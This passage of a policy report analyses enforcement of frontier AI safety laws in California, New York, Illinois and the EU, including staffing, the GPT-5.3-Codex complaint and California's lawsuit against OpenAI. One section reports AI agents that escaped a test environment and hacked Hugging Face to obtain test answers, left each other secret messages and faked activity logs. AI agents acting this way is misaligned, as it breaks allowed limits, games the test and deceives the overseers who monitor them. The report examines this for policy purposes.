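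The campaign has not stopped the states from legislating. Six months after Trump's order, they were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that in July the administration was still citing Colorado's 2024 act as a reason to limit state laws, although the state had already repealed it. In late October the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. By early December Congress had not passed a statute overriding the state laws.

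### Repeal and fading over ten years

Suppose a law that officials are enforcing has a 3 percent chance of repeal each year and an 8 percent chance of fading. Both numbers are invented, and "repeal" here means any open rollback that removes the law's main duties. The chance that neither happens is 89 percent in a given year and about 31 percent over ten years (0.89 to the tenth power). Splitting the remaining 69 percent in the ratio 3 to 8 gives about a 19 percent chance that repeal comes first and a 50 percent chance that fading does.

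If the risks are constant, the ratio stays at 3 to 8 over any length of time. A longer period only makes it more likely that one of the two events has happened.

Two changes make the example more realistic. The first delays the start of enforcement, because legislators can repeal a law as soon as they have passed it, but enforcement cannot fade until it has started. The second allows a new attorney general or a private plaintiff to revive a faded law. The table shows the results after ten years if enforcement starts two years late and, separately, if each faded law has a 10 percent chance of revival every year. For simplicity, nobody repeals a law while it is faded.

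| Assumption | Repealed | Faded | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risks start at once and faded laws stay faded | 19% | 50% | 31% |
| Enforcement starts two years after passage | 21% | 41% | 37% |
| Each faded law has a 10% yearly chance of revival | 20% | 33% | 46% |

The last two rows each add up to 99 because of rounding. Fading is more common than repeal in every row, but its lead shrinks from 31 points to 13 when laws can revive. The example also treats fading and repeal as independent risks. They probably aren't independent, because companies have less reason to seek the repeal of a law that nobody enforces.

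The real risks are hard to estimate because quiet nonenforcement, unlike repeal, usually leaves no public record for researchers to find decades later. The Fifteenth Amendment, which has barred states from denying the vote because of race since 1870, is an extreme example. Mayhew and Yan refer to its "generations-long non-enforcement" and observe that it never prompted a repeal drive, so it would look like a complete success in a history of repeals.

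The effect on a count can be large. Of 100 laws in the first row of the table, 19 end in repeal and 50 fade. If researchers find every repeal but only 20% of the faded laws, they will count 19 repeals and 10 cases of fading, and conclude that repeal is almost twice as common. They would have to find 38% of the faded laws to get equal counts.

The AI record is also biased toward repeal because it is so short. Colorado could repeal its act before ever enforcing it, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too little time for enforcement to build up and then decline. Even if the yearly risk of enforcement fading were high, one would not expect the record to include a faded frontier AI law yet.

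## How frontier AI laws have been staffed, funded and enforced so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect. But he relied on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, and has not publicly brought a case for penalties under SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not take effect until January 1, 2027. So most of the evidence so far is about how legislators designed the laws, which offices are preparing to enforce them, and how California responded to one major incident.

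### What the four laws require

The EU AI Act covers many kinds of AI, but its rules for developers of general-purpose models most closely resemble the three state laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Register, publish a safety framework, file quarterly risk assessments, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Similar to California's and New York's, plus audits | Document models; for the most capable ones, also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |
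| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Yearly outside audits | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |

SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Each developer must publish a framework describing whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly summary of the bill, the state sets no standard for what the framework must say or how safe the models must be. A developer must, however, follow the framework it publishes.

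California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

The public cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU rules, though SB 53 lets employees sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger. All three laws also provide for regular reviews. California has to revisit SB 53 every year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and New York's new AI office will recommend changes to the RAISE Act.

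### Who will do the work

New York's AI office got its first full-time employee about three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, will be deputy director of the office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT will register developers, receive their incident reports and risk assessments, and publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models.

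The state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit on November 17 to lead enforcement of the act. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will also work on digital scams, cybersecurity, chatbots that talk to suicidal users, and fake intimate images. New York City's consumer department had a similar mix of duties, and it favored cases that were easy to prove and got money back for workers. If James's unit does the same, it could spend years on other cases and check few safety frameworks.

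California divides the work between two existing bodies. Developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the attorney general's Department of Justice decides whether to sue. Eight of the department's lawyers signed the OpenAI complaint along with Bonta. The department can evidently staff a major AI case, but the size of that team doesn't show how many of its employees check compliance with SB 53.

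The European Commission announced in 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people. Only some of them supervise model developers, because the office also promotes AI research and adoption. It has been able to impose fines for breaches of the rules on general-purpose AI only since August 2026, so a lack of fines by that December would be weak evidence that it does not enforce them.

None of these figures can serve as a baseline for measuring later cuts, because none is a count of the people working on a single law. A wider survey suggests that shortages are common. StateScoop reports that at least 46 states have put somebody in charge of AI, but 56 percent of the officials surveyed had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent called staffing a major challenge. But those officials mostly manage their own governments' use of AI and do not police developers.

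Charging developers fees could make the offices less dependent on general budgets. If a ten-person office cost $2 million a year and five developers split the bill, each would pay $400,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue even for the smallest developer covered by SB 53's main duties. The objection that fees would be too high is therefore weaker here than it was for Berkeley's nanoparticle rule, which also applied to only a few facilities.

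### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, which was about the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, at that level, the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

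OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

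The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public case has followed. The office may have looked into the complaint privately and decided it would lose a case, so it is unclear whether it neglected the complaint.

The episode reveals a problem with holding developers to their own promises. Developers with vague frameworks are harder to sue, so lawsuits over precise wording could encourage developers to write vaguer ones. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they say so. Still, the public framework let a small group check OpenAI's conduct without help from the state. Outsiders can keep doing this even if the attorney general loses interest, although they cannot impose a penalty.

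### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed computer environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had given these agents a cybersecurity test, and they broke in to get the answers. The California Assembly's background paper cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

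SB 53 apparently did not require a report to the state about the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for one, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The reason lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 share word for word. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. For the fourth kind, a model has to meet three conditions:

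- It deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does this outside a test designed to produce such behavior.
- The way it does this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. They were unsure about the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the third the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and cost little.

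The case for deception has become stronger since Snow spoke. More than two weeks later, in late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. The third condition could still rule out a report, and Cal OES told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

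If Snow's reading is right, New York and Illinois will not require developers to report a similar attack in 2027 either. The EU's rules may be broader. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. The gap in the state laws dates from their drafting, so fading attention did not cause it.

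A state would learn little even from a reportable incident because, as Arnold and Llerena note, the state laws require not much more than a date and a short summary. They recommend that states collect reports of unexpected or alarming events before anyone is hurt, and give agencies the power to demand details.

Annual outside audits might have revealed more, but in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required them. METR and Redwood could therefore investigate only what OpenAI allowed. The company limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked.

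Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. This is another case of null compliance, because a developer that files no incident reports may be breaking the law or may have had no incidents to report.

Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told Fortune that tougher rules could also make it harder for competitors to catch up with OpenAI. Biogen had similarly mixed motives when it accepted Cambridge's rules on recombinant DNA, and the city's law became stronger with the company's support.

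### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit followed about seven weeks later.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Rijo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI,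 says it lost control of AI agents* that the company had publicly reported only 27 of these events. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The suit's two causes of action accuse OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance. Neither is a claim for penalties under SB 53, though a breach of SB 53 could in principle help to prove an unlawful business practice. But the state presents the case as an ordinary use of consumer protection and nuisance law against a new technology, in a passage that *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes.

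Some of the allegations involve duties much like those in SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they are easier to use here. Under them, he does not have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident or argue over the wording of OpenAI's framework. SB 53 also excuses misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

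The older laws also offer better remedies. Bonta is asking for court orders on how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines. Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. But courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so the total could be far higher.

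The suit shows that California can act against a frontier developer without relying on SB 53. It also makes enforcement of SB 53 harder to judge, because a count of cases against AI developers will include a major one in California in 2026 that is not evidence that officials are enforcing the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. Those duties could go unenforced while Bonta's successors continue to win large cases under other laws.

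SB 53 has also given the state less information than Bonta needed. His office had to use subpoenas, and it says OpenAI answered them with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Under a transparency law that worked well, the state might have learned about the other losses of control before anyone had to investigate.

Other officials and groups have acted without a frontier AI law. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California in November. They argue in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies cannot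 control their systems, and they ask a court to intervene.

If the nonprofits succeed, private plaintiffs could take on some of the enforcement that SB 53 leaves to the attorney general. The nonprofits' main obstacle is that the Unfair Competition Law has, since 2004, required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let an organization meet this requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to counter the practice it challenged. The four nonprofits could try the same argument, but the companies will probably contest it.

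### Growing enforcement or a temporary peak

The activity of 2026 fits two explanations. One is that states are gradually building the capacity to enforce new laws. The other is that officials are responding to a burst of public attention and will lose interest when it passes. Either would produce new offices, subpoenas and lawsuits in the year of a famous AI incident.

California's record gives some support to the second account. The February complaint was technical and attracted little attention, and no public action followed. The July attack was dramatic and made news around the world, and the state sued within about four months. But the cases also differed in harm. Nobody claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex had hurt anyone, while the agents in July broke into another company's computers, so a conscientious attorney general might have chosen the same case even if the press had covered neither.

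New York looks more like a state building the capacity to enforce its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act seven months before the attack, and the state would have needed staff by January 2027 even without it. James announced the enforcement unit two weeks after the November elections, so it was unlikely to be a campaign gesture. Public attention probably still helped. By September, Hochul was presenting the first hire at a news conference and saying the state could look into requiring a "kill switch" to shut down AI systems.

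Public attention to AI may not have peaked yet, so officials may become more active before they become less active. Observers will be able to tell the two accounts apart only after a year or two without a major incident. If the states are building lasting capacity, they will replace investigators who leave and bring some routine cases, such as one over a missing report.

### Where enforcement could weaken

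In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system of independent safety audits, StateScoop reports, but he leaves office in January 2027. The next governor can let the order lapse without asking the legislature, and will also control Cal OES. The attorney general, who is elected separately, decides whether to sue under SB 53. This gives the law some protection from a change of governor, but makes enforcement depend on one official.

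Yearly budgets and unfilled posts are a risk for all of these offices. Cal OES also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, so it will often have good reason to move staff from reading AI reports to other work.

Hardly anyone outside Cal OES and the developers would notice if a developer reported less often, because much of the reporting is confidential. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. Summaries are normally due every three months, but according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. A developer could therefore go from four summaries a year to one without breaking the law, and outsiders would have no public documents to compare.

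Cal OES will also report to the governor and the California Legislature every year, but it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These exceptions are reasonable, but an overworked or timid office could use them to publish very little. Public frameworks avoid this weakness because anyone can see when one disappears or goes out of date.

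Another provision lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. This would spare developers duplicate paperwork. But if a federal agency then stopped enforcing its rule, California might receive few reports, even though SB 53 had not changed and Congress had not preempted it.

The computing threshold can also become outdated. Suppose developers learn every year to get the same abilities from half as much computing. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth of that after three years, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. That would be well below California's threshold but still above 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. A year later, the model would fall below the EU's threshold too.

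The largest developers would stay covered because they keep training bigger models, so the threshold would mainly miss smaller companies with models that are dangerous by today's standards. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change. The legislature would have to pass it, and by then it might have lost interest in AI.

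### Tests from 2027 to 2028

Several dates already in the laws will give better evidence than the events of 2026.

| Date | What to check | What would suggest active enforcement | What would suggest weak or fading enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January 2027, every year | California's summary of incident reports | It appears on time and says how many reports arrived | It is late, nearly empty or missing |
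| 2027 | New York's first year | All the known large developers register, and the state pursues any that do not | Obvious gaps in the register, with no response |
| From 2028, every year | Illinois's audits | Every covered developer has an audit, and officials follow up the problems | Missing audits, or audits that nobody reads |
| By August 2028 | The European Commission's review of its AI Office | More staff for supervising models | Cuts, or no review |

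California's first summary will be hard to interpret. If Cal OES is right that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, the summary for 2026 could list no incidents, even though OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control that year. That would reflect the narrow definition of an incident more than neglect by officials. Later summaries will be more useful because they can be compared with earlier ones. For example, a fall in the number of confidential risk assessments would be a warning sign if the number of developers had not fallen.

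New York's registration requirement may help enforcement in other states. A developer that registers as large in New York will find it hard to claim in California that SB 53 does not apply to it, since both laws use a $500 million revenue threshold. Comparing data broker registries worked the same way. Outsiders can make this comparison only if New York publishes the register, or at least the names on it.

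The number of cases New York brings in 2027 will be a poor measure of enforcement, because even a diligent office may need a year to investigate its first case. DIGIT's staff numbers at the end of the year will be more informative. If Gilman still has only a few colleagues then, the state will have trouble checking quarterly assessments from every large developer, even if the governor strongly supports the law.

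Illinois's audits should be the clearest of these tests because they are due every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The law covers only a handful of developers, so completed audits would be easy to count if the state disclosed which companies had filed them. Judging their quality would take more work. In New York City, state auditors found potential problems that the responsible department had missed, so Illinois could have a second reviewer re-examine a few audits each year. The state must also decide who may see the auditors' findings. Arnold and Llerena criticize limits in some state laws on sharing information about developers' internal use of AI, and warn that this information could end up "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".
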